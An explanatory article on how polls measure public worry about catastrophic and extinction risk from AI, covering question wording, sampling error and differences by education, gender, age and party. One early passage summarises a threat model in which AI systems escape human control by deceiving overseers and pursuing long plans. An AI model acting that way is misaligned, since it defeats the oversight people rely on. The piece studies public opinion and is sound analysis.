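# Who worries about catastrophic AI risk, and what the pattern of worry can tell us

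## What counts as worry about catastrophic AI risk, and how polls measure it

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will lead to mass death or the collapse of civilisation. The most extreme claim is that AI could drive humanity extinct or permanently deprive it of control over its own future, either by acting on its own or because people use it to do harm. AI researchers disagree about this claim, as do economists, company executives and the public. Since 2023, pollsters and academics have asked tens of thousands of people about it. The answers vary with education, politics, profession and country. They also vary with what exactly the pollster asked, so two surveys on "AI risk" may have measured quite different things.

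The subject reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research and advocacy non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. It called on the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader from Meta had signed. The statement gives no probability for the risk. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% could have signed it as sincerely as someone who thinks it is 60%, so we can infer little from a signature about how likely the signatory thinks extinction is.

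Attention rose again in September 2026. A researcher left the industry, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and a few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI firms to slow down, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

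### The claim in dispute

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Catastrophic risk is a wider class that includes any risk of mass death or civilisational collapse, even if humanity could recover. Extinction counts as catastrophic only if it comes too early. As the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out at some point whatever it does, if only because of the heat death of the universe.

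The difference between the two classes affects what a survey counts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. It defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population, or over 800 million people, within five years. Humanity could still recover from such an event. A permanent AI takeover in which few people died would be an existential catastrophe but would not meet this definition.

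The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, gives three conditions for AI systems to escape human control. The systems would need the ability to undermine that control, for instance by deceiving their overseers and carrying out long plans. They would also need a tendency to use that ability, and people would have to deploy them where they had the access to do damage. Those who find this plausible note that the relevant abilities are improving, that developers cannot fully predict what behaviour training will produce, and that competition puts pressure on companies to spend less on safeguards. A person could also give a system the tendency by building or instructing it to escape control, out of malice or a belief that humans should have less control. Sceptics reply that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch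 dangerous behaviour in time. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the worry before today's AI systems existed.

### Four different measurements

Pollsters can ask people how likely an AI catastrophe is, how concerned they are about one, how the risk ranks against other dangers, or how they feel about AI in general. People who write about polls often treat the results as interchangeable.

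Probability is a less exact measure than it looks, because people attach their numbers to different outcomes, periods and assumptions. A person's own probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe is called P(doom), shorthand from the internet forum LessWrong that spread widely in 2023. Paul Christiano, later head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, wrote in 2023 that he saw roughly a 50% chance of humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of an AI takeover. Either figure could be called his P(doom). Hinton has given 10–20% when he takes other people's views into account and over 50% as his own independent impression. Assumptions about the pace of progress matter as much. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030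 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid.

Most public polls instead ask how concerned people are, or how likely they think something is in words such as "somewhat likely", which nobody can confidently convert into a percentage. An early YouGov poll, from April 2023, shows that people's concern about an event doesn't always match how likely they think it is. YouGov asked 1,000 American adult citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction. For AI, 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned and 44% called it at least somewhat likely. But AI ranked fifth of the nine by concern, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change, and near the bottom by likelihood, just ahead of a global inability to have children. By contrast, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it.

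General unease about AI is even further from worry about catastrophe. *AI Crosstabs* (2026) contains the results of a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy body. The institute asked respondents whether they were more excited about the growth of AI or more concerned about its risks, without specifying the risks. A respondent may have been thinking of lost jobs, scams, children's schoolwork or a nearby data centre. None of the poll's questions mentions extinction.

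The two kinds of answer therefore need separate names. *Extinction concern* means an answer to a question that mentions the end of humanity, human survival or extinction by AI. *General AI concern* means an answer to a broad question about AI's harms, and does not measure extinction concern.

A hypothetical respondent, a hospital pharmacist named Maria, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity this century at 2%. She is very concerned about it, because 2% strikes her as an appalling gamble with everyone's life. On a list of nine dangers, she ranks AI seventh, since she thinks nuclear war and pandemics are both likelier and closer. Asked whether she is more excited or more concerned about AI overall, she answers "somewhat excited" because it saves her an hour of paperwork a day. A pollster who asked only how concerned she was about extinction would put Maria among the most worried people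 in the country. One who asked only how she felt about AI overall would put her among the enthusiasts, and both would have recorded her answer accurately. A person can just as consistently hold the reverse combination of views, resenting AI for taking their work while thinking that talk of extinction is science fiction.

### Medians and means

When people estimate the probability of extinction, their answers tend to cluster near zero, with a long tail of much higher ones, so the mean can be far above the median. Suppose seven people answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 30% and 80%. The median (the middle answer) is 2%, while the mean (the sum divided by seven) is 17%. A headline writer can accurately report either "experts see a 2% chance" or "experts see a one-in-six chance".

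The median describes the typical respondent, and it would stay at 2% if the most worried person moved from 80% to 100%. The mean gives each person's estimate equal weight, so it reflects the alarmed minority that the median does not show. But a few extreme answers, including careless ones, can shift the mean a lot. A large gap between the two shows that a minority is far more worried than the rest. Careful surveys of this kind therefore give both.

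### Who answers

In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from the whole population, for example from a list of addresses, so that everyone has a known chance of selection. Calculations of sampling error rely on this kind of selection. Probability samples are slow and expensive, and many polls on AI instead use opt-in panels of volunteers who have signed up to take surveys online.

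Pollsters adjust samples of volunteers to resemble the population. YouGov first drew a random sample of people from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, balanced by gender, age, race, education, region and voter registration. It then picked panel members to match that sample. Finally, it weighted the answers, counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less, based on past votes, party identification and demographic traits. In the AI Policy Institute poll, which surveyed 1,007 likely voters from web panels, 320 respondents (32%) were college graduates. Weighting raised their share to 37%, so the average graduate counted as about 1.16 people and the average non-graduate as 0.92. The correction was much larger for some other groups. Only 55 respondents were Hispanic, about 5% of the sample, and weighting raised their share to 11%, so each counted roughly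 double.

Weights can correct only for traits that the pollster has measured and has a population figure for, so they cannot correct for whatever makes a person join an online panel. This could bias polls about AI risk. YouGov found in 2023 that 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never used them. If web panels contain more AI users than the general population of the same age and education, which would not be surprising, even a perfectly weighted panel would overstate extinction concern.

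Who pays for a poll also matters. The AI Policy Institute now calls itself an independent research organisation, and its founder separately runs a lobbying group. An earlier version of its mission page used the phrase "research and advocacy non-profit" and gave its purpose as seeking political solutions to potential catastrophic risks from AI. In a funding appeal, the institute credits its polling with getting policymakers to take AI risk seriously. This doesn't make its numbers false, and it publishes its full tables (82 pages in this case), but it is a reason to read the question wording before the percentages.

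### How big a gap between groups has to be

Those tables, called crosstabs, break each answer down by group, such as college graduates and everyone else. Most claims about who worries rest on crosstabs, and readers often misjudge them because the margin of error a pollster prints applies to the whole sample. A comparison between two groups has a larger margin, since each group is smaller than the sample and has its own error.

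Call the two groups' percentages p₁ and p₂, written as fractions, and their sizes n₁ and n₂. The 95% margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Each term under the root is the sampling variance of one group's result. The variances of two independent groups add up, the square root turns the sum into a standard error, and 1.96 standard errors on either side cover 95% of the outcomes that chance would produce. The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split, so pollsters usually set both fractions at 0.5. For the 320 graduates and 687 others in the AI Policy Institute poll this gives

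1.96 × √[ 0.25/320 + 0.25/687 ] = 1.96 × 0.0338 = 0.066

or 6.6 percentage points. Before any adjustment for weighting, then, a gap between graduates and non-graduates of less than about 6.6 points could be noise. The six-point gap in that poll between the shares who were "mostly concerned" about AI falls just short. It may be real, but a poll of this size cannot distinguish it from no gap at all. Halving the threshold would take four times as many respondents.

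Weighting widens the margin of error, because a sample in which some people count more than others gives less precise estimates than a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample of 1,007 would have an overall margin of 3.1 points. The institute states 4.2, presumably to allow for the weights, which is the margin for a random sample of about 540 people. If the loss of precision is similar in both education groups, the threshold for a gap between them rises from 6.6 points to about 9. Results for smaller groups are too imprecise to be much use on their own. The result for the 55 Hispanic respondents, for example, has a margin of about 13 points either way even before adjusting for the weights.

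The number of comparisons also increases the chance of a false positive. The poll contains 25 questions about AI, each broken down by gender, party, race, education, age and 2024 vote. At a 95% threshold, about one in twenty comparisons between groups with identical views will show a statistically significant difference by chance. If graduates and non-graduates held identical views, and someone compared them on one answer to each question, about one of the 25 comparisons would, on average, show such a difference.

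## How the wording of the question changes the answer

In American polls from 2025 and 2026, the share of people who appear worried that AI will end humanity ranges from 16% to 73%. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 16% picked AI as one of the most likely causes of human extinction. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The two polls were thirteen months apart, but time cannot be the main explanation for the gap, because two pollsters got answers 40 points apart in April 2023.

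Other polls fall in between. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Politico asked how big the risk was, in a poll covered by The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The Argument, an American online magazine, asked voters whether extinction was likely and published the result as *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). In the same week, The Economist/YouGov (2026) tested a much blunter claim. YouGov (2025) repeated a question about concern first asked in 2023, and in early 2026 it asked a version that did not name AI.

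The table lists these questions from the lowest result to the highest. Quotation marks enclose words from the questionnaires, and the rest is paraphrase.

| Poll | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov | 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 adult citizens | Which of eleven listed causes are "the most likely to cause human extinction"? Pick up to three | 16% picked "Robots / artificial intelligence" |
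| The Economist/YouGov | 29 May–1 June 2026 | 1,604 adult citizens | Agree or disagree: if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die | 22% agreed, 50% disagreed |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| YouGov | 18 February–1 March 2026 | 2,177 adult citizens | How concerned are you that a technology will cause the end of the human race? | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
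| YouGov | 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race? | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely is it that this will come true at some point: "AI will destroy humanity"? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| Politico, reported by The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
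| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |

### What moves the number

It takes very little to count as worried in Quinnipiac's poll. Quinnipiac asked whether future systems *could potentially* threaten survival, and the hypothetical pharmacist Maria, who puts the risk at 2%, would answer "very concerned". It takes far more to agree with the Economist/YouGov statement, adapted from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that everyone dies once anybody builds a superintelligence. YouGov (2026) concluded from the answers that most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat. Less than four months later, Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, drew the opposite conclusion from the Politico poll. The same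 person could have contributed to both results, because someone who thinks a superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone would disagree with Yudkowsky's claim and could well call the risk "significant" in the Politico poll.

Adding a condition to a question can also raise the share of people who express worry. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, found that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". People who fully expect those safeguards can still agree with this statement. The question also doesn't mention extinction, so it measures only general concern about AI.

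Most of the questions in the table set no time limit, which lets people count the very distant future. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 American adults in April 2023 and estimated that 9% thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. YouGov asked the same month with no time limit, and 44% called extinction by AI at least somewhat likely. The two surveys also used different answer scales, so the time limit can't account for the whole gap.

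The share of people counted as worried also depends on which answers we add up. In the Politico poll, 17% see extinction as almost certain, 37% see at least a significant risk and 63% see at least a moderate one. Counting only the strongest answer lowers Yahoo/YouGov's figure from 53% to 20%, the June 2025 figure from 43% to 16%, and Quinnipiac's from 73% to 38%. Most of the results are then much closer together, though Quinnipiac's is still higher.

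The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents might take it to mean how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. So it asked separately about worry in daily life, and estimated that 72% of adults worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all.

### Ratings, lists and "not sure"

When a poll limits how many dangers people can pick from a list, even people who are very worried about AI may leave it out. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 55% picked nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic and 22% an asteroid, but anyone who ranked AI fourth could not pick it. The effect of the question format was large in the April 2023 polls. YouGov got its 44% for AI by having people rate nine causes one at a time, while only 4% chose AI when Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause.

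The other options on a list also affect how often people pick AI. In the August 2025 poll, Republicans, who seldom picked climate change, picked AI more often than Democrats did (18% against 12%). When YouGov asked in early 2026 how concerned people were about technology ending the human race, Democrats were more concerned than Republicans. Switching from a rating to a list can therefore reverse which group appears more worried.

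Asking about a single danger has the opposite bias. In its April 2023 poll, before naming any causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it later asked about nuclear weapons ending the human race, 66% were at least somewhat concerned. The second figure should not be higher, since anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end humanity has reason to be concerned that humanity will end. YouGov attributed the difference to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more plausible than the general category that contains it.

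Yahoo/YouGov offered a "not sure" option on most questions but not on whether AI would destroy humanity, so everyone who answered had to call that likely or unlikely. Just before this, the pollsters had asked whether AI's effect on humanity would be mostly positive, mostly negative or equally both, with a "not sure" option. Only 47% chose "mostly negative", so at least 6% of the sample said AI was likely to destroy humanity without saying its effect would be mostly negative. Most of them were probably undecided people who took the middle or unsure option when they had one and "somewhat likely" when they didn't.

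Responses to the other statements in that set of questions also suggest that people tended to agree with whatever statement they were given. Some 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% that it would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. At least 24% must have said both, which is odd, though not strictly contradictory. 60% also expected AI to help solve problems like cancer and climate change. Similar shares of respondents rated hopeful, dismissive and frightening predictions as likely, so it is hard to treat the 53% as a considered forecast.

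But the missing option can't explain the whole gap. If we leave out everyone who neither agreed nor disagreed with Yudkowsky's claim, the share agreeing rises only from 22% to 31%, still far below 53%.

Question order seems to have had little effect. In its first poll of April 2023, with 20,810 respondents, YouGov asked about extinction right after questions on AI overtaking human intelligence and on an open letter that warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics objected that these questions primed people. For its second poll, YouGov moved the question about the letter to later in the questionnaire, dropped the one about intelligence, added eight other dangers, and asked about concern only if respondents hadn't called the outcome impossible. Concern was 46% both times, though the effects of these changes could have cancelled out. The second poll also included a cleaner test,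 which randomly assigned people to one of three wordings of a question about pausing AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the letter's warning, and 60% with the warning and a rebuttal. These differences are far smaller than the one produced by asking people to rank dangers instead of rating them.

### What people picture when they say yes

After its survival question, Quinnipiac asked which concerned respondents more, and 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% gave no opinion. The 73% therefore doesn't measure how many people fear that AI will escape control and act against us. Many of the 73% may be thinking of terrorists, hostile governments or AI companies, whose leaders 74% of the same respondents trusted little or not at all.

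The 33% figure excludes anyone who fears autonomous AI but is more afraid of human misuse, because the question allowed only one answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published twelve days earlier, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

How a question describes AI may also affect what people imagine. Early in 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9% expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did, though it also offered more answer options, which may explain part of the difference. Both polls measured general concern about AI, but answers to a question about extinction could depend just as much on whether people picture a chatbot or a thinking machine.

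### Change over time

The two highest results in the table both come from September 2026, but they are not enough to show that fear has surged. Public First, which ran the Politico poll, interviewed people only days after the Anthropic researcher resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown. That news may well have raised the numbers, but we cannot tell by how much because the table has no identical questions asked before and after that week.

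YouGov's question about AI ending the human race is the best guide to real change because the firm has repeated it. The share of people at least somewhat concerned fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs. It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. The ten-point fall is well beyond sampling error, but the six-point rise from March to June is less certain. YouGov gives a margin of about 4 points for the June sample. If the March sample was of similar size, the margin for the difference is about 5.7 points, slightly less than the rise. April 2023 may have been a temporary peak, since the open letter was in the news then.

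General concern about AI followed a different trend. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives six years of answers to the same question. The share of people more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, and 52% again in June 2026. Between 2023 and 2024, extinction concern fell by ten points while general concern hardly changed, so a trend in one cannot be inferred from a trend in the other.

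The effect of September's news is unclear even for general concern. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from 18 to 21 September, reported a rapid rise in concern. People may have become more alarmed about AI's risks to the country or the world without expecting more harm in their own lives.

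### Percentages and odds

Wording can change the answer even when a survey asks for a number instead of a phrase like "somewhat likely". Karger and colleagues (2023), who ran a forecasting tournament on existential risk, also reported an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI would cause human extinction. Some gave a percentage and others gave odds of "1 in X". Typical estimates in the two formats differed by a factor of nearly a million.

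A 2% risk is a million times as large as a risk of 1 in 50 million. Among eight billion people, a 2% risk of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a risk of 1 in 50 million means 160. The larger risk would justify almost any precaution, while the smaller one is below many risks that governments ignore.

The most likely explanation is that people start with a feeling such as "very improbable" and look for a number to match. On a percentage scale, 1% or 2% looks tiny and few people think of writing 0.000002%, but one in a million comes to mind easily when the question asks for odds. If respondents had a definite probability in mind, they would give about the same answer in either format. The odds format may pull estimates down just as artificially as percentages push them up, so answers given as odds aren't necessarily closer to what people believe.

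So nobody should put the public's average P(doom) into a cost-benefit calculation. Comparing groups or years is safer when the question format is the same, because any distortion affects both sides. These comparisons can still be wrong, because people who are comfortable with very small numbers may use a percentage scale differently from people who are not.

### Likely, but not a priority

People who call extinction likely rarely treat AI as an important political issue. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters held the belief but didn't rank AI that high, which leaves about 2% who did both. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who think extinction likely, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. Allowing for rounding, the belief made almost no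 difference to whether a voter considered AI a top issue. In a poll that Gizmodo covered in April 2026, AI came 29th out of 39 issues, though it was gaining importance faster than any other.

The belief may be shallow. Rethink Priorities warned that questions on such an unfamiliar subject may elicit "pseudo-opinions", which people form only when asked. The odds experiment and the strange combinations of answers in the Yahoo/YouGov poll both fit this. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, makes the milder claim that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives.

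People may instead believe in the danger but set it aside because they can do nothing about it. Rethink Priorities found that daily worry about AI was more closely associated with expecting general harm than with expecting extinction, and suggested that people may dwell on threats like job loss because they can plan for them. Asking people for their top two issues also has the same defect as giving them a list of extinction causes, since AI is counted only if it displaces issues like the cost of living or healthcare. If helplessness is the reason, people should favour action when someone else offers to take it, and 86% in the Quinnipiac poll supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slow development. But respondents give up nothing by saying so, and people who only fear for their jobs might give the same answer.

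Better evidence that the belief has some substance comes from the consistency of people's answers. Rethink Priorities found that people who thought extinction within 50 years more likely were also more supportive of a pause in AI research. Purely random answers would show no such link. Opinions about AI's overall effect are also fairly stable. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a probability sample interviewed twice, about four months apart. The correlation between people's first and second answers about AI's expected impact on the country was 0.64, close to the 0.66 for how often they used AI. This question measures general concern about AI, however, and a similar test of concern about extinction would be more informative.

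On balance, the view that these opinions are shallow explains more. Helplessness could explain why people don't dwell on extinction, but not why their estimates change nearly a millionfold with the answer format. Many Americans seem to have a real sense that AI could be very dangerous, but no settled view of how dangerous. Such opinions could change quickly if the danger seemed closer. Between Annenberg's two survey waves, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country barely changed, while opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%.

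## Education, gender, age and politics in the American public

American pollsters have published more about who feels uneasy about AI than about who thinks it could end humanity, and the two patterns differ. For example, women are much more uneasy about AI than men, but in August 2025 they were about as likely as men to name it as a probable cause of human extinction.

The table compares groups on three questions. In one, YouGov (2025) asked people to pick up to three causes from a list of possible causes of human extinction. In another, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters in June 2026 whether they agreed that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems and that Congress should address it. The last column uses the institute's broad question about excitement and concern. The statement about losing control doesn't mention human survival, but it is closer to extinction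 concern than the broad question is.

| Group | Picked AI as a likely cause of extinction (YouGov) | Agreed about losing control (AI Policy Institute) | Somewhat or mostly concerned about AI (AI Policy Institute) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| College graduates | no figure | 86% | 57% |
| Everyone else | no figure | 82% | 55% |
| Men | 16% | 84% | 47% |
| Women | 17% | 83% | 65% |
| Youngest adults (under 30 for YouGov, under 35 for the institute) | 21% | 77% | 41% |
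| Aged 65 and over | 11% | 89% | 73% |
| Democrats | 12% | 87% | 61% |
| Republicans | 18% | 82% | 52% |
| White | 16% | 85% | 62% |
| Black | 17% | 79% | 36% |

The figures below from NBC News, Reuters/Ipsos, Fox News, Rasmussen Reports, AP-NORC and Pew all measure general AI concern.

### Education and income

These polls don't show worry about extinction rising or falling with education, but they are a weak test. YouGov broke its August 2025 answers down by income but not by education. In that poll, 21% of people with family incomes of at least $100,000 included AI in their choices, compared with 15% of those with less than $50,000. This 6-point gap could be noise, since it would have to reach about 8 points to stand out, given the size of the two groups and some allowance for weighting.

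On losing control of AI, graduates and others differ by four points only because fewer graduates were unsure (7%, compared with 11% of the rest). Among those who gave an opinion, about 93% of each group agreed. But agreeing with the statement meant accepting both a danger and a mild political response, and more than four in five people did, which leaves little room for groups to differ.

The link between education and general concern about AI depends on what a poll asks. In a March 2026 NBC News poll, negative views of AI became less common as education rose, but Reuters/Ipsos found in June that fear of job loss was spread evenly across education levels. These results are compatible, since a graduate can like using AI and still expect it to take people's jobs.

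Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute (2025), a polling firm and a free-market advocacy group, asked 1,067 likely voters how concerned they were about AI. The share who were "very concerned" varied little with education. It was 33% among those who had stopped at high school, 31% among those with a college degree and 32% among those with a graduate degree. But the college group was more likely to be at least "somewhat concerned", at 76% compared with 65% of the high-school group.

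Strong concern varied more with income. In the same poll, 35% of voters with incomes below $50,000 were very concerned, compared with 24% of those with incomes between $100,000 and $200,000. Fox News reported in April 2026 that 54% of voters in households with incomes of at least $100,000 viewed AI favourably. People with higher incomes may expect to gain from AI, or at least to cope with the disruption. However, in YouGov's August 2025 poll, high-income respondents were more likely than low-income respondents to feel positive about AI (32% against 25%) and also to feel negative about it (46% against 37%), because fewer were neutral or unsure.

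Education affects which remedy people prefer. When the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between no regulation and a ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe, 63% of graduates and 63% of non-graduates chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety rules, 25% of non-graduates chose the ban, compared with 13% of graduates. Non-graduates may have less faith that regulators can make companies follow rules, rather than more fear of AI, since the two groups were equally likely to choose a ban over no regulation.

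### Gender

The one-point difference between men and women on YouGov's extinction list is far too small to be meaningful. On general AI concern, the AI Policy Institute found an 18-point gap, about twice what chance would readily produce. The gap was even wider in the share who were "mostly concerned", which was 44% of women and 23% of men. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 40% of women and 31% of men thought AI's drawbacks for society outweighed its benefits.

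One possible reason is that women are on average more risk-averse, as experiments with gambles tend to find. A risk-averse person should want more precaution against a technology with uncertain effects. When the AI Policy Institute's respondents had to choose between a ban and no regulation, 26% of men and 10% of women chose no regulation. But risk aversion should matter at least as much when the stakes are highest, and women were no more likely than men to agree that we might lose control of AI. The extinction list is a poor test of this explanation, because a woman who rated all eleven dangers higher than a man did could still pick the same three.

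Women might also expect more of the harm to fall on them, for instance through sexual deepfakes or the automation of clerical work. If so, the gap should be widest where women have most to lose. It also appears in healthcare and medicine, where YouGov found that 50% of men and 37% of women thought AI had had a positive effect, but women do much of the work in healthcare, so this doesn't rule out the explanation. For *What concerns people about AI?*, a study for the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. surveyed 403 Americans in October 2025 about 16 possible harms, from scams to weaponised drones. People who worried about one usually worried about the others too, which is stronger evidence against the explanation because it fits a broad difference in outlook better than a set of separate dangers to women. YouGov also found that men are more likely than women to have used AI for many purposes,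 so some of the difference may come from familiarity.

The remaining explanation is the "white male effect", which Flynn, Slovic and Mertz described in 1994. They surveyed 1,275 white and 214 non-white Americans about environmental and health hazards such as nuclear waste. White women saw much more risk than white men, but non-white women and men gave similar ratings, close to those of white women. Most of the gap between white men and everyone else came from about 30% of the white men, who rated the risks as extremely low. These men had more education and higher incomes than the other respondents, held more conservative views and trusted the authorities more. The other white men were not very different from everyone else.

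Kahan and colleagues surveyed about 1,800 Americans, measuring whether people favoured hierarchy or equality, and individual freedom or collective responsibility. White men who favoured hierarchy and individualism were unusually dismissive of environmental and gun risks. In 2007, the researchers argued that people resist claims that threaten activities on which their group's status depends. They called this identity-protective cognition. For example, a man whose standing comes from running a factory has a reason to doubt that factories poison rivers.

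Two polls found more general concern about AI among white people than among Black people, the reverse of what the 1994 pattern would predict. The gap was 26 points in the AI Policy Institute's poll (see table), and in YouGov's August 2025 poll 42% of white respondents and 25% of Black respondents felt negative about AI. Neither pollster published separate figures for white men, but in the institute's poll they were probably more concerned than Black respondents. White men made up 73% of the men in its weighted sample, and 47% of all men were concerned. If only 36% of white men were concerned, the same share as among Black respondents, about 77% of the other men would have to be. That is hard to believe because overall concern in the non-white groups ranged from 36% to 50%.

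This evidence has weaknesses. In opt-in panels, careless or bogus answers come disproportionately from people who claim to be young or Hispanic, which could distort comparisons by race. White respondents in the institute's poll were also older, and older people were more concerned. The Rasmussen poll found 38% of Black voters and 30% of white voters very concerned, a gap within the margin of error. The racial pattern may also differ between concern about extinction and general concern. In YouGov's first poll of April 2023, Black respondents were somewhat more worried than white respondents about AI ending humanity.

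Some of the 1994 profile does fit AI. Fox News found that majorities of high earners and Republicans viewed AI favourably. In the NBC News poll, which The Greek Courier (2026) republished, men over 50 were one of the two most positive groups. Their net favourability (the favourable share minus the unfavourable share) was plus 2, compared with minus 41 among women aged 18 to 49. People who view AI favourably are thus more often male, well-off and conservative, but there is little sign that they are especially likely to be white.

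### Age

Young adults were more likely than old ones to pick AI as one of their three choices on YouGov's extinction list (21% to 11%). The gap is a little larger than the margin of error, and YouGov's first poll of April 2023 also found younger people more concerned about extinction by AI. The limit of three choices doesn't explain the gap, because under-30s also used one of their choices on climate change far more often than older people did. But people over 65 were the most likely to agree that we could lose control of AI. This may be partly because fewer of them were unsure (7%, compared with 15% of those under 35).

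On general AI concern, young people have changed more than anyone else. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 31% in 2021. The question had different wording in 2021, as Pew Research Center (2026) notes in its full results, so the following year is a safer starting point. The figures from then on are:

| More concerned than excited | Under 30 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
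| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Concern rose sharply in every age group in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT. After that it kept rising only among the young, and it fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. As a result, the gap between the youngest and oldest groups shrank from 20 points in 2024 to four in 2026.

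Roughly three in ten adults under 30 in 2026 were under 18 when Pew interviewed people in December 2022. Even if all of these newcomers were more concerned than excited, and everyone else had kept their 2022 views, the share who were more concerned would be about 50%, still short of 55%. So the newcomers can't account for the whole rise, and many people must have changed their minds.

Jobs are probably one reason young people have become more worried about AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States rose from 61% to 73%, while among people over 65 it rose from 58% to 63%. Pew has also found that adults under 30 are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for them personally, and that most of them expect it to make connection and creativity harder. These concerns are not about human survival, so young people's fear of extinction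 may not have grown as much.

Pollsters disagree about how young adults now view AI. NBC News found that AI had a net favourability of minus 44 among voters aged 18 to 34, among the worst of any group. The AI Policy Institute found that people of the same age were by far the least concerned. Pew's result falls between these two and is the most trustworthy, because Pew draws its panel at random. Careless answers may have affected the institute's figures, even though its weights took account of whether people passed attention checks. About 32% of its youngest respondents opposed safety tests for the most powerful AI systems, compared with 4% of those over 65. Their opposition could reflect real enthusiasm for AI, but we would also expect it if some of them were clicking at random.

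### Politics

The clearest change in extinction concern is political. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. A typical YouGov sample includes a few hundred people from each group, so the difference between them has a margin of error of about 10 points. The 3-point gap in 2023 could have been chance, but the 17-point gap in 2026 is almost certainly real.

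The partisan gap seems to have opened recently. In early 2026, when YouGov asked about an unnamed technology ending the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. Republicans had picked AI more often than Democrats on the August 2025 extinction list, by six points, but that difference is within the margin of error after allowing for weighting, so it is weak evidence that Republicans were ever more worried.

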